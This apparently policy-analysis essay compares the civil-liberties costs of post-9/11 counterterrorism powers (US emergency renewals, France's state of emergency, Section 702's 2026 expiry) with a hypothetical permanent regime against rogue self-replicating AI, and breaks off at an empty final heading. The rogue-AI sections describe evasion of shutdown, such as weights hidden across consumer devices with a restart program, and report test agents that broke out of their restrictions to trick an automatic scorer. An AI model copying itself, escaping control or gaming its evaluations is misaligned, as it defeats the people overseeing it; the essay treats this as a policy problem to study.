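# Surveillance and civil-liberties costs of permanent threat management, from counterterrorism to rogue AI

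## Threats that are held down rather than ended

A threat-management regime is a set of laws, agencies and routines that keeps a threat at a tolerable level, with no planned end. Counterterrorism since the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the best-documented example. No government expects to eliminate terrorism, so agencies keep watching and screening people and disrupting plots. After a quarter of a century, this work has produced surveillance powers that agencies can use at any time, an emergency declaration that US presidents renew every year, and large agencies whose budgets depend on the threat. Some AI researchers now think AI systems that copy themselves from computer to computer under nobody's control could become a second threat of this kind, one that governments could hold down without ever being sure of removing it.

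Suppression means holding a threat down by continuous effort, while eradication means getting rid of it for good. Smallpox was eradicated. It last spread naturally in 1977, and health workers kept searching for cases until the World Health Organization declared the disease gone in 1980, which made routine vaccination unnecessary. Influenza is only suppressed. It comes back every winter, and health services prepare a new vaccine each year with no plan to stop. The smallpox campaign could end because the virus no longer survived in any host and inspectors could verify this.

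### What sets such a regime apart

A war can end when one side achieves its aim. In 1982 Britain sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands, and the fighting stopped in June when the Argentine garrison surrendered and Britain had the islands back. Counterterrorism has no comparable end point, because there is no single enemy force whose surrender would end the threat.

Ordinary criminal law comes closer, since nobody expects to end burglary either. But burglary law applies to people for what they did or tried to do, and a court tests the evidence. Many threat-management powers are based on risk instead, so they apply to people whom nobody suspects of anything, as when every airline passenger walks through a scanner. The distinction is not always clear, since Britain and France both punish preparation that stops well short of an attack, and much of counterterrorism is ordinary police work.

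The attacks of 2001 also produced a short emergency of the usual kind. On the morning of 11 September, the US aviation regulator ordered all civil aircraft to land, and two days later it began to let them fly again. The grounding ended when it had served its purpose, but the federal passenger screening that Congress set up that November continues.

### Why the aim matters in law

A legislature can use a sunset clause to end a power on a fixed date. It can also tie the end to an event, such as a surrender, or to a measurable condition set in advance. The limit "until the threat is gone" works if the government is trying to eradicate the threat and can tell when it has succeeded. If the government aims only to suppress the threat, the power has no planned end, even though nobody voted to make it permanent.

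Ten years without an incident are equally consistent with the threat having faded and with the powers working, so they don't help much in deciding whether the powers are still needed.

In September 2001, the US Congress authorised force against those behind the 9/11 attacks, in order to prevent further ones, and set no end date. *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) concerned an American citizen whom the military held as an enemy combatant. Four Supreme Court justices read the authorisation as allowing detention for as long as the fighting in Afghanistan continued, relying on an old rule of war that a country may hold captured fighters until hostilities end. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote for the four, added that this understanding "may unravel" if the conflict turned out to be entirely unlike the wars behind the rule. A conflict that nobody plans to finish differs from those wars because they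 were expected to end.

A lasting power may still be the right response to a lasting threat. But its stated purpose no longer determines when it should end, so a time limit has to come from somewhere else.

A standing power is one that officials can use at any time. An emergency power is one they can use only during an emergency or while a declaration of one is in force. Oversight means that people outside an agency, such as judges, legislators or inspectors, can see how it uses its powers and correct it.

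### The measures after September 2001

The table lists the main measures in the United States, Britain and France, with French titles in translation.

| Period | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Declaration of a national emergency; Authorization for Use of Military Force; USA PATRIOT Act | Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act | Everyday Security Act |
| 2002–2006 | Homeland Security Act (2002); Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act (2004) | Prevention of Terrorism Act (2005); Terrorism Act (2006) | Act on the Fight against Terrorism (2006) |
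| 2008–2011 | FISA Amendments Act (2008) | Counter-Terrorism Act (2008); Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act (2011) | |
| 2015–2017 | USA FREEDOM Act (2015) | Counter-Terrorism and Security Act (2015); Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Intelligence Act (2015); state of emergency (2015–2017); Act on Internal Security and the Fight against Terrorism (2017) |
| 2021 | | Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Act | Act on the Prevention of Terrorism and on Intelligence |

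The list mixes both kinds of power. France's state of emergency unlocked emergency powers, while the PATRIOT Act mostly created or widened standing ones, some with expiry dates. The list also understates the British total, because Parliament had passed its main Terrorism Act in 2000, before the attacks. A few of the listed laws also limited surveillance. The USA FREEDOM Act cut back one programme, and Section 702 of the 2008 Act, which allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual court orders, lapsed under its sunset clause in June 2026.

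### What a rogue AI population would be

A rogue AI population would be a group of AI systems that run and copy themselves on computers outside the control of any responsible operator. It would most likely be made up of AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such a population might start. One or a few agents gain the ability to copy themselves, obtain computing capacity and evade shutdown, and the copies keep running after the task is over. The organisation that launched the agents may believe it has shut them down.

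"Rogue" means only that an AI system has no operator. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that some such systems might spread widely and still be far from able to do large-scale harm.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching off the computers that run a rogue AI works when people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. A single model on known hardware will often meet these conditions. Copies scattered across many machines are hard to trace, and any machine that investigators miss can become a source of new copies.

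Copying is also the main reason to doubt that anyone could eradicate such a population. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and Barnett puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers routinely leave copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints during training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), but a few can run it afterwards. Nobody has worked out how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

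Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours halting frontier development. The argument about deletion mainly concerns how one government could convince another that it had deleted a model, so the difficulty would arise even if the model had never escaped. This matters for any law that lasts "until the threat is gone", because inspectors could confirm the end of smallpox, but there is so far no equivalent way to confirm that a model has been deleted.

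A rogue system might also survive by hiding. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops a rogue system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. A contained system can still survive, and if the authorities lift containment too early, they face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and restarts the system when the authorities seem to be relaxing. Gruetzemacher concedes that such a system might need excessive computation and run very slowly. The scenario is speculative and deserves less weight than the copying problem, which follows from ordinary facts about software.

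The same framework includes a less exotic case, a "swarm" of unsophisticated agents spread across cloud servers and home devices. They are hard to eliminate because they are so widely dispersed and keep replicating.

Eradication might sometimes work. Software needs a machine to run on, and a capable system that has only just escaped still depends on hardware that investigators can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this period the self-exfiltration window, and a fast enough response within it might eliminate the system. Much depends on how small a computer the system can run on. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Those figures concern training, but systems that need less computing power to train also tend to be smaller, so the number of computers where one could hide is probably growing.

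### Why suppression would run through compute and networks

Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. The list runs roughly from the least to the most harm that shutting each one down would do to everybody else, so data centres and networks are the first targets. Data centres are also comparatively easy to find. According to Barnett, relatively few large ones hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and a few factories make virtually all the high-end chips.

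People with government experience favoured the same measures in exercises run in 2025 by RAND, a US policy research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four tabletop exercises with about fifty officials, former officials and analysts in all. The participants played the president's national security advisers during a huge cyberattack, and a week into the story they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. In response, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Many of them judged that current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible. That judgement owes much to the scenario, in which the agents had already spread through digital systems worldwide. In two of the exercises, participants also raised civil-rights concerns about building shutdown switches into large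 numbers of networked products.

Those concerns arise because a population of rogue AIs would use the same data centres and networks that carry everyone else's messages, payments and medical records. An agency can't search for the AIs without seeing some of that data.

It is less clear which measures would be permanent. Gruetzemacher writes that one sure way to neutralise a rogue system is to keep some or all of the containment measures on indefinitely, for example by restoring power but leaving networks disconnected, but considers this extreme and unlikely unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Barnett's minimum is milder and would start earlier. Under it, once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, released or not, governments should monitor what its developer's chips are running and keep up surveillance in case someone smuggles the weights out. A permanent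 regime would therefore probably involve far more surveillance than disconnection.

### How far this is hypothetical

Nobody has publicly documented a rogue AI population, but some of the conditions for one exist separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that frontier agents in controlled evaluations have already tried to copy themselves and to move off their assigned machines. It adds that current systems may have no persistent motivation to do so, but that the leading laboratories are training models to be more autonomous and to pursue longer-term goals.

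In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research and found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt 2026).

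OpenAI had launched these agents in its own test environments and remained responsible for them, so they were not a rogue population in the sense defined here. The case is evidence of how agents behave when they get past their restrictions, but much weaker evidence of whether they could keep running outside those environments for long.

Interpretations of it differ even within one document. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly, gives as the default interpretation that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It then raises a graver worry, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The web page for the panel's full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk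 of Losing Human Control*, notes that the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also notes that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

The AI side of the comparison is therefore a forecast, while counterterrorism has a record of twenty-five years of statutes, court rulings and audits. Researchers can use that record to examine how such powers last and spread, and when governments have given them up. The question is whether a permanent system for suppressing rogue AI, working through computers and networks that everyone uses, would entrench similar powers, and which safeguards could prevent that.

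## Emergency declarations that are renewed for decades

A legal emergency consists of a government's declaration, the powers it gives officials, and the facts cited to justify it. Any one of these can change without the others. On 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran and froze the Iranian government's property. The last hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency is still in force. When Donald Trump renewed it in November 2026, he gave a different reason in the Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026). He wrote that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements they made in January 1981.

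### How the National Emergencies Act works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because old emergencies had remained in force after their causes had ended. A Senate committee had found four, according to Little's History.com article: Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, one declared by Harry Truman, and two declared by Richard Nixon. The Act ended all four and set a procedure for new ones.

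The procedure starts when the president declares an emergency. The Act doesn't define "emergency", so the decision is almost entirely the president's. According to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, a declaration makes available powers in 137 provisions across federal law. Goitein runs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on these powers. The provisions cover subjects from military deployment to farming. Some allow the president to shut down or take over communications facilities, which a government might well want to do if it were fighting something inside computer networks. The president must name the provisions to be used, but can add more later in another published order.

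Many of these powers require only a declaration of emergency. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, puts their number at nearly 100 and adds that courts often decline to examine whether the emergency is real because they regard that as a political question. Diamond is a fellow at an environmental law organisation and a critic of the Trump administration's use of emergencies.

An emergency declaration lapses on its anniversary unless the president renews it. To renew it, the president sends Congress a notice and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within the 90 days before the anniversary. Congress doesn't have to vote on the renewal, and the president doesn't have to produce evidence for it.

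Congress can also end an emergency itself. The Act's text suggests that Congress would vote on each emergency every six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020). But neither house held such a vote until 2019.

Since 1983, it has been much harder for Congress to end an emergency. The original National Emergencies Act let Congress do so by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled out this kind of device, known as a legislative veto. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country, and the House of Representatives had voted to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can make a legislative change only by passing it through both houses and presenting it to the president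 for signature, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* explains. A concurrent resolution fails the second requirement because it never goes to the president.

Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution instead, which the president can veto. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, this raised the threshold for ending an emergency against the president's wishes from a simple majority to a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If every member votes, that is an increase from 218 to 290 votes in the House and from 51 to 67 in the Senate.

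In 2019, President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell well short of overriding him. Under the 1976 rules, which didn't require the president's signature, those votes would have ended the emergency. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, with a joint resolution that President Joe Biden signed.

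### About fifty emergencies in force

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to June 2026. Based on their listed statuses, about 50 were still in force at the end of that period. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a similar, undated count.

The total is approximate because presidents sometimes neither end an emergency nor renew it. Barack Obama declared one over swine flu in 2009, and nobody formally ended it. The same happened to a 2020 emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid, and in August 2026 Trump declared a new one on the subject in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). An emergency over Iranian oil lapsed by accident for two months in 2018 because one year's renewal notice went out early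 and the next came too late.

Presidents have revoked about thirty emergencies, including those over Nicaragua in 1990, South Africa in 1991 and Zimbabwe in 2024, although new emergencies replaced several of them. The South African case is unusual because Congress had set conditions in advance. A 1986 law listed what the apartheid government had to do before sanctions could end, including releasing Nelson Mandela, and President George H. W. Bush revoked the emergency after finding that the government had met the conditions.

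Most of the emergencies that ended concerned a particular government or conflict. The declarations over weapons proliferation (1994), drug traffickers (1995), terrorism (2001), organised crime (2011) and malicious hacking (2015), which target lasting kinds of wrongdoing, are all still in force. When a president revoked an older declaration of this type, a broader one already covered its subject or took it over at the same time. This group is small, but an emergency over rogue AI would belong in it, since there would be no government to change its policy and no peace agreement to sign.

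### Proclamation 7463

George W. Bush signed Proclamation 7463 on 14 September 2001, declaring an emergency because of the attacks three days earlier and the "continuing and immediate threat" of more. The wording of the renewals has barely changed. Bush (2003) wrote in *Message to the Congress on Continuation of the National Emergency* that the terrorist threat behind the declaration "continues" and that the emergency must therefore continue. Trump (2025) used the same two sentences in *House Document 119-88*, with the dates changed.

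The most recent renewal, in September 2026, was the 25th in a row, according to Zhang (2026) in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, an article for the left-leaning news site Truthout. The reason given was again that "the terrorist threat continues". If a government aims only to suppress terrorism, this reason will still apply at every annual renewal.

The proclamation grants narrower powers than its reputation suggests. The official text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, lists nine provisions, nearly all of them about military staffing. The most important lets the Pentagon call up as many as a million reservists at a time, for up to two years each, without their consent. Others lift limits on the size of the forces and the number of senior officers, or allow the Coast Guard to recall retired members and keep current ones past the end of their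 enlistment. Bush later added powers over military construction and appointments. None of the nine authorises surveillance. Surveillance powers rest mainly on ordinary statutes, which would remain in force if the president let the emergency lapse.

The staffing powers were clearly useful while the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, but presidents have renewed the emergency six times since the last American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021. The emergency has also been useful for other purposes. In October 2017, Trump amended one of the orders made under it so that the Air Force could recall retired pilots to ease a shortage.

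Bush declared a second emergency that month, in Executive Order 13224, and presidents have kept renewing both. The order lets the State Department and the Treasury designate people and groups as global terrorists and freeze their assets. The second emergency probably matters more from day to day, because every new designation depends on it.

### Authorisations to use force

The 2001 authorisation to use military force doesn't even need a yearly notice to stay in effect. Only another law can end it, and the president can veto any bill that would do so.

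The scope of the 2001 authorisation for the use of military force has grown without any new vote. It covers those who planned, committed or aided the 9/11 attacks, or harboured the people responsible. Later administrations read this to include "associated forces", a phrase that doesn't appear in the text. From 2014 the Obama administration relied on it for the war against Islamic State, a group that had publicly split from al-Qaeda. It argued that Islamic State had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which American forces had been fighting for years, and that the split didn't cancel the authority to fight it. That reading is defensible, but it shows how an authorisation without an end date can be applied to a changing enemy for decades.

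Congress repealed two comparable authorisations, for force against Iraq in 1991 and 2002, in the annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025. By then the first war had been over for 34 years, and Saddam Hussein's government, the target of both authorisations, had fallen 22 years earlier. Repeal was easy to support because Iraq was now a partner and current operations could rely on other authority. While the old authorisations remained in place, however, they could still be used to justify new force. The first Trump administration cited the 2002 one as part of its legal case for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

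Even here, repealing the war authorisation did not end a separate emergency over Iraq, because it was declared under a different law. Bush declared the emergency in May 2003 to protect Iraq's reconstruction fund. Obama ended those protections in 2014 but left the emergency in place, along with later measures that depended on it, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

### Are most renewals just sanctions?

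The long list of emergencies may be less worrying than it looks. In 2019, 31 of the 34 emergencies in force fell under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported from Brennan Center data. The 1977 law lets a president freeze the property of foreign people and governments, and ban dealings with them, during a declared emergency. If one of these declarations lapses, the sanctions that depend on it generally lapse too. Renewal therefore keeps a targeted policy in place, and most of the people that policy affects live abroad.

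Critics of emergency rule accept much of this. Goitein writes that presidents have always treated the 1977 law as a general grant of sanctions power, and that Congress has largely accepted this. A 2019 bill to give Congress more control over emergencies, backed by senators from both parties, left sanctions emergencies out of its new review procedure.

The defence fits the period before 2019 well. Until then, by Goitein's count, presidents had declared only five emergencies outside the sanctions law, all in response to sudden events such as the 9/11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Trump broke that pattern in 2019 by declaring an emergency to build his border wall. In 2022 Biden also tried to use emergency powers to cancel student debt, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan.

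Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to a New York Times analysis published in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term and had reached at least twelve by the end of August 2026. Several of the new ones used the sanctions law, so counting the emergencies declared under it is no longer a reliable way to measure how many are about sanctions.

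Diamond looked instead at executive orders and proclamations that use emergency powers outside the sanctions law. In one year, Trump issued roughly as many as any other president since 2000 had issued in four or eight years. The method is crude because it picks out documents containing the word "emergency" and doesn't distinguish major uses of power from minor ones. Diamond thinks the figures are probably too low because they omit actions by federal agencies and deployments of the National Guard.

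The clearest domestic case is the energy emergency that Trump declared on the first day of his second term. Agencies have used it to stop coal plants from closing and to scale back environmental reviews. Trump renewed it in January 2026, arguing in the Federal Register notice that without more reliable domestic energy the country would be vulnerable to hostile foreign powers. Diamond replies that the same administration was blocking wind farms, which makes little sense if energy is scarce. The declaration also allowed Trump to use a waiver in the Defense Production Act, a law on directing private industry. The waiver removes limits on the president's power to steer investment, and its only condition is that an emergency exists. On a single day in April 2026, Trump issued five determinations that relied on the energy emergency.

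Courts can still stop a president who claims more power than a statute gives. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that Trump had imposed under the sanctions law. Chief Justice John Roberts echoed Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The ruling left the emergency declaration in place. Trump ended the tariffs, but the next month he renewed the emergency over trade deficits that had been their basis (Congressional Record, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Trade Practices*, 2026). The tariffs were open to challenge because the sanctions law lists what a president may do and doesn't mention tariffs. Judges have much less basis for limiting a power whose only condition is an emergency.

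One sanctions emergency has already been used for AI policy. Obama declared it in April 2015 over hacking from abroad, and Trump renewed it most recently in March 2026. In January 2021 Trump used it to call for rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. In 2023 Biden's executive order on AI called for those companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. That would have been an early form of compute monitoring, the collection of information on who holds AI chips, where they are and what they are running. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a president could still use the emergency to seek similar rules.

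### France and the move into ordinary law

Some emergency powers can also continue after the emergency ends, if a legislature copies them into ordinary law. They can then last longer than powers that need yearly renewal, because nobody has to sign anything to keep them in force.

French President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, after attacks by gunmen and suicide bombers that killed 130 people in and around Paris. He used a 1955 law dating from the Algerian war. The French procedure is stricter on paper than the American one, because the government needs a vote in parliament to extend an emergency beyond twelve days. Parliament voted to extend this one six times. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency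 for another six months.

The emergency let prefects, who represent the central government in each department, order searches of homes by day or night without a judge's approval. The interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to twelve hours a day and make them report to the police up to three times daily. The authorities needed serious reasons to think that someone's behaviour threatened security and public order, but they didn't need evidence of a crime.

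The National Assembly's law committee, which monitored the results, had counted about 4,300 searches and more than 600 house-arrest orders by December 2016. About 60 terrorism-related proceedings had followed, some 20 of them for terrorist conspiracy. If all 60 came from searches, that is roughly one for every 70 searches. Officials could answer that the searches also turned up weapons and intelligence, and that disrupting a plot may leave nothing to prosecute. But the emergency lasted nearly two years, and most of the searches took place in the first three months, when the police could still catch people by surprise.

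France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, just after a new counterterrorism law took effect. The law allowed the authorities to close places of worship, set up security zones around events, restrict the movements of individuals and search homes to prevent terrorism. The government argued that France could leave the emergency only if it kept the most useful tools, with better safeguards. The law did include some real safeguards. A judge now had to approve each home search in advance. The minister could no longer confine people to their homes, but could order them to stay within an area at least as large as their municipality, for no more than twelve months in total. UN human-rights experts still warned that the law would make exceptional powers a normal part of French life.

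Parliament first approved these four measures only until the end of 2020, then extended them to July 2021 and later made them permanent. France ended up with weaker powers than it had used during the emergency but stronger ones than it had before the attacks. This fits the ratchet thesis, which holds that state power grows in crises and never fully falls back afterwards.

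## Surveillance laws with expiry dates: the case of Section 702

France's parliament gave its 2017 measures an expiry date and later removed it. The US Congress kept an expiry date in every renewal of Section 702, its 2008 law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. The law expired in June 2026, but the surveillance has continued.

### What a sunset clause is for

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of a surveillance power then need votes to keep it, so they have to persuade colleagues that it is still necessary. Without a sunset clause, the power stays in place unless its opponents pass a repeal, which the president can veto.

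Legislators often add sunset clauses to powers they grant in a hurry after an attack, when they know little about how agencies will use them. The clauses let them decide again a few years later, with more evidence. In principle, this is a stricter test than the yearly renewal of US national emergencies, which the president can do alone.

The quality of a decision to renew a surveillance law depends on the information behind it, and much of the evidence about surveillance is secret. An expiry date also has little effect on an agency if the surveillance can continue after the law expires.

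### How Section 702 works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs spying within the United States. Under it, the government normally needs a separate order for each target from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. To get an order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

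Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It replaced individual orders with a yearly approval of the whole programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The programme is still running under the last of these approvals.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write one or more certifications. Each certification names a category of intelligence, such as terrorism, weapons proliferation or the activities of foreign governments, and comes with rules on how analysts may choose targets, how long agencies may keep what they collect about Americans, and how they may search it. The court checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It can approve the certification for up to a year or send it back. In February 2025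 the court rejected a certification on drug trafficking, then approved it in April after the government tightened the rules protecting Americans' data.

Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and at the FBI choose the targets without needing the court's approval. A target must be a foreigner whom the analyst reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have or exchange foreign intelligence. The target doesn't have to be a suspected terrorist or spy. The analyst then enters a "selector", such as a phone number or email address, and the agency collects the communications linked to it.

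American companies supply the data. Most of the messages come from firms that run email and similar services, and others come from telecoms companies, through the cables that carry internet traffic. The government sends these companies directives, which are binding orders to help. A company that objects can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt.

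Analysts may not target Americans, or anyone else inside the United States. But when a target abroad emails someone in Ohio, the agency collects that message, which officials call incidental collection. The agencies can later search the stored data for a particular American's messages without a warrant, and this has become the main dispute in Congress.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes yearly figures for the number of Section 702 targets. Its first transparency report, in 2014, estimated 89,138 targets in 2013. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists 268,590 in 2023, 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025. The number has nearly quadrupled in twelve years, rising every year except 2020, when the pandemic probably reduced it. By comparison, the individual orders that FISA normally requires covered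 an estimated 606 targets in 2025.

These figures are rough. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target unless analysts have linked it to another, which may overstate the number of people targeted. But a target can also be a group, and the count leaves out everyone who writes to a target. The rise itself isn't evidence of abuse, since people use more accounts than they did in 2013 and the agencies pursue more subjects. Congress changed some of the programme's rules when renewing it, but it never limited the number of targets, which kept growing from one renewal to the next.

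### The government's case

The legal argument for the programme begins with where the data is stored. If a suspect in Yemen uses an American email service, the messages are stored in the United States, so the 1978 Act could require a court order to read them, even though the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad. Individual applications take time to write, and many useful targets would fail the legal test because someone can know about a plot or a weapons shipment without being an agent of a foreign power.

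Officials also say that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, relies on information from Section 702, according to NPR reporting cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy news site anoni.net. That figure comes from the agencies that want to keep the programme, and it can't show how much of the information they could have obtained in another way.

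Outside reviewers have supported parts of the case. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined classified files for a 2014 report and found about 30 cases in which Section 702 information had revealed a previously unknown terrorist or plot. More than a quarter of the NSA's terrorism reports drew on Section 702 information. In the best-known case, from 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan and saw a message asking for urgent help with making explosives. The sender, Najibullah Zazi, lived in Colorado and was preparing to bomb the New York subway. The agency found him through incidental collection, the feature of the programme that worries critics most.

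Thirty cases in about six years is a real benefit, though it is hard to weigh against the programme's roughly 90,000 targets at the time. The board's evidence is also more than ten years old. Since then the programme has become more important for tracking foreign governments and hackers. It has been useful there too, but that purpose differs from the one that made the original surveillance seem urgent in 2001.

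### From a secret programme to a law with an end date

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders, if one party appeared to have links to terrorism. This authorisation also had a time limit. According to a 2009 report by the inspectors general of five agencies, Bush had to renew it about every 45 days, and intelligence officials wrote a new assessment of the terrorist threat before each renewal. Bush renewed it every time, once in March 2004 without the Justice Department's agreement. The short deadline did little to restrain the people who reviewed the programme, because they were the ones who wanted it.

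The *New York Times* revealed the surveillance in December 2005. In January 2007 the administration brought it under the surveillance court's authority, but a judge soon narrowed what the court would allow, and officials asked Congress for a new law. That August, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which was set to expire after six months.

That law expired in February 2008, after a short extension, because the House and Senate couldn't agree on whether to protect phone companies from lawsuits over the secret programme. Directives already in force remained valid. Within a week, the attorney general and the intelligence director told Congress that some companies had held back cooperation and that the country had lost intelligence as a result. The companies soon resumed cooperating. Yahoo was already fighting its directives in the surveillance court. The court ruled that the directives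 and its power to enforce them had survived the expiry, and it ordered Yahoo to comply.

Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which created Section 702 and gave the phone companies the protection they wanted. The table shows the main votes on the programme, leaving out extensions of only a few weeks.

| Enacted | Expiry date | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 (Protect America Act) | February 2008 | 227–183 | 60–28 |
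| July 2008 (FISA Amendments Act) | December 2012 | 293–129 | 69–28 |
| December 2012 | December 2017 | 301–118 | 73–23 |
| January 2018 | December 2023 | 256–164 | 65–34 |
| December 2023 (in the annual defence act) | April 2024 | 310–118 | 87–13 |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | 273–147 | 60–34 |

The 2012 renewal was the least like a fresh decision. Most of the public and many legislators knew little about the programme, and the vote came three days before the deadline. Six months later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing how companies such as Google and Microsoft handed over data under Section 702. Later renewals involved more open debate and brought some new limits. The 2018 act required the court to approve rules for searching the data. The 2024 act put the FBI's internal restrictions on searches into law but widened the surveillance in other respects. Republican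 rebels in the House had that renewal cut from five years to two, so the law came up again in 2026.

### How the law expired in 2026

President Donald Trump urged Republicans to "kill" FISA in 2024. By March 2026, he wanted an 18-month extension of Section 702, citing military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). Section 702 was due to lapse on 20 April.

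House Speaker Mike Johnson first tried a five-year extension and then an 18-month one. Both failed because about 20 Republicans who wanted stronger privacy rules joined most Democrats in opposing them. Shortly after two in the morning on 17 April, the House approved a ten-day extension without a recorded vote (PBS, *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*). On 29 April it passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. Forty-two Democrats voted for the renewal and 22 Republicans voted against it (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026).

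The Senate declined to take up that bill. On 30 April both houses instead passed a second short extension, to 12 June. The House vote was 261 to 111. In return, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has fought the programme for years, got a deal on declassification. According to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), it guaranteed that the government would declassify a secret opinion of the surveillance court within 15 days. In practice, two senior senators wrote to ask the administration to publish the court's latest order in that time. The order was still secret in early December.

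Senate leaders of both parties were close to an agreement when Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte, a housing finance official, had sent prosecutors allegations of mortgage fraud against several of Trump's opponents. The director helps write the certifications and oversees the agencies that search the data, so many Democrats who had supported Section 702 no longer wanted to renew it.

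On 5 June a motion to begin debate on a renewal failed in the Senate, with Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Josh Hawley among the Republicans voting against it (Knox, *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*, 2026). Six days later the House rejected a last-minute extension by 218 votes to 198. Dragu counted 19 Republicans among the noes in *FISA 702 Defeated* (2026), an article for a conservative magazine opposed to the law. In April, 22 Republicans had opposed the three-year bill, so most of the lost support was probably Democratic.

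The sunset clause repealed all of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702, on 12 June. The Senate tried again the following week, but Roll Call's *Wrapup* (2026) reported a new setback after Trump slowed the nomination of Jay Clayton as permanent intelligence director.

### Why collection continued

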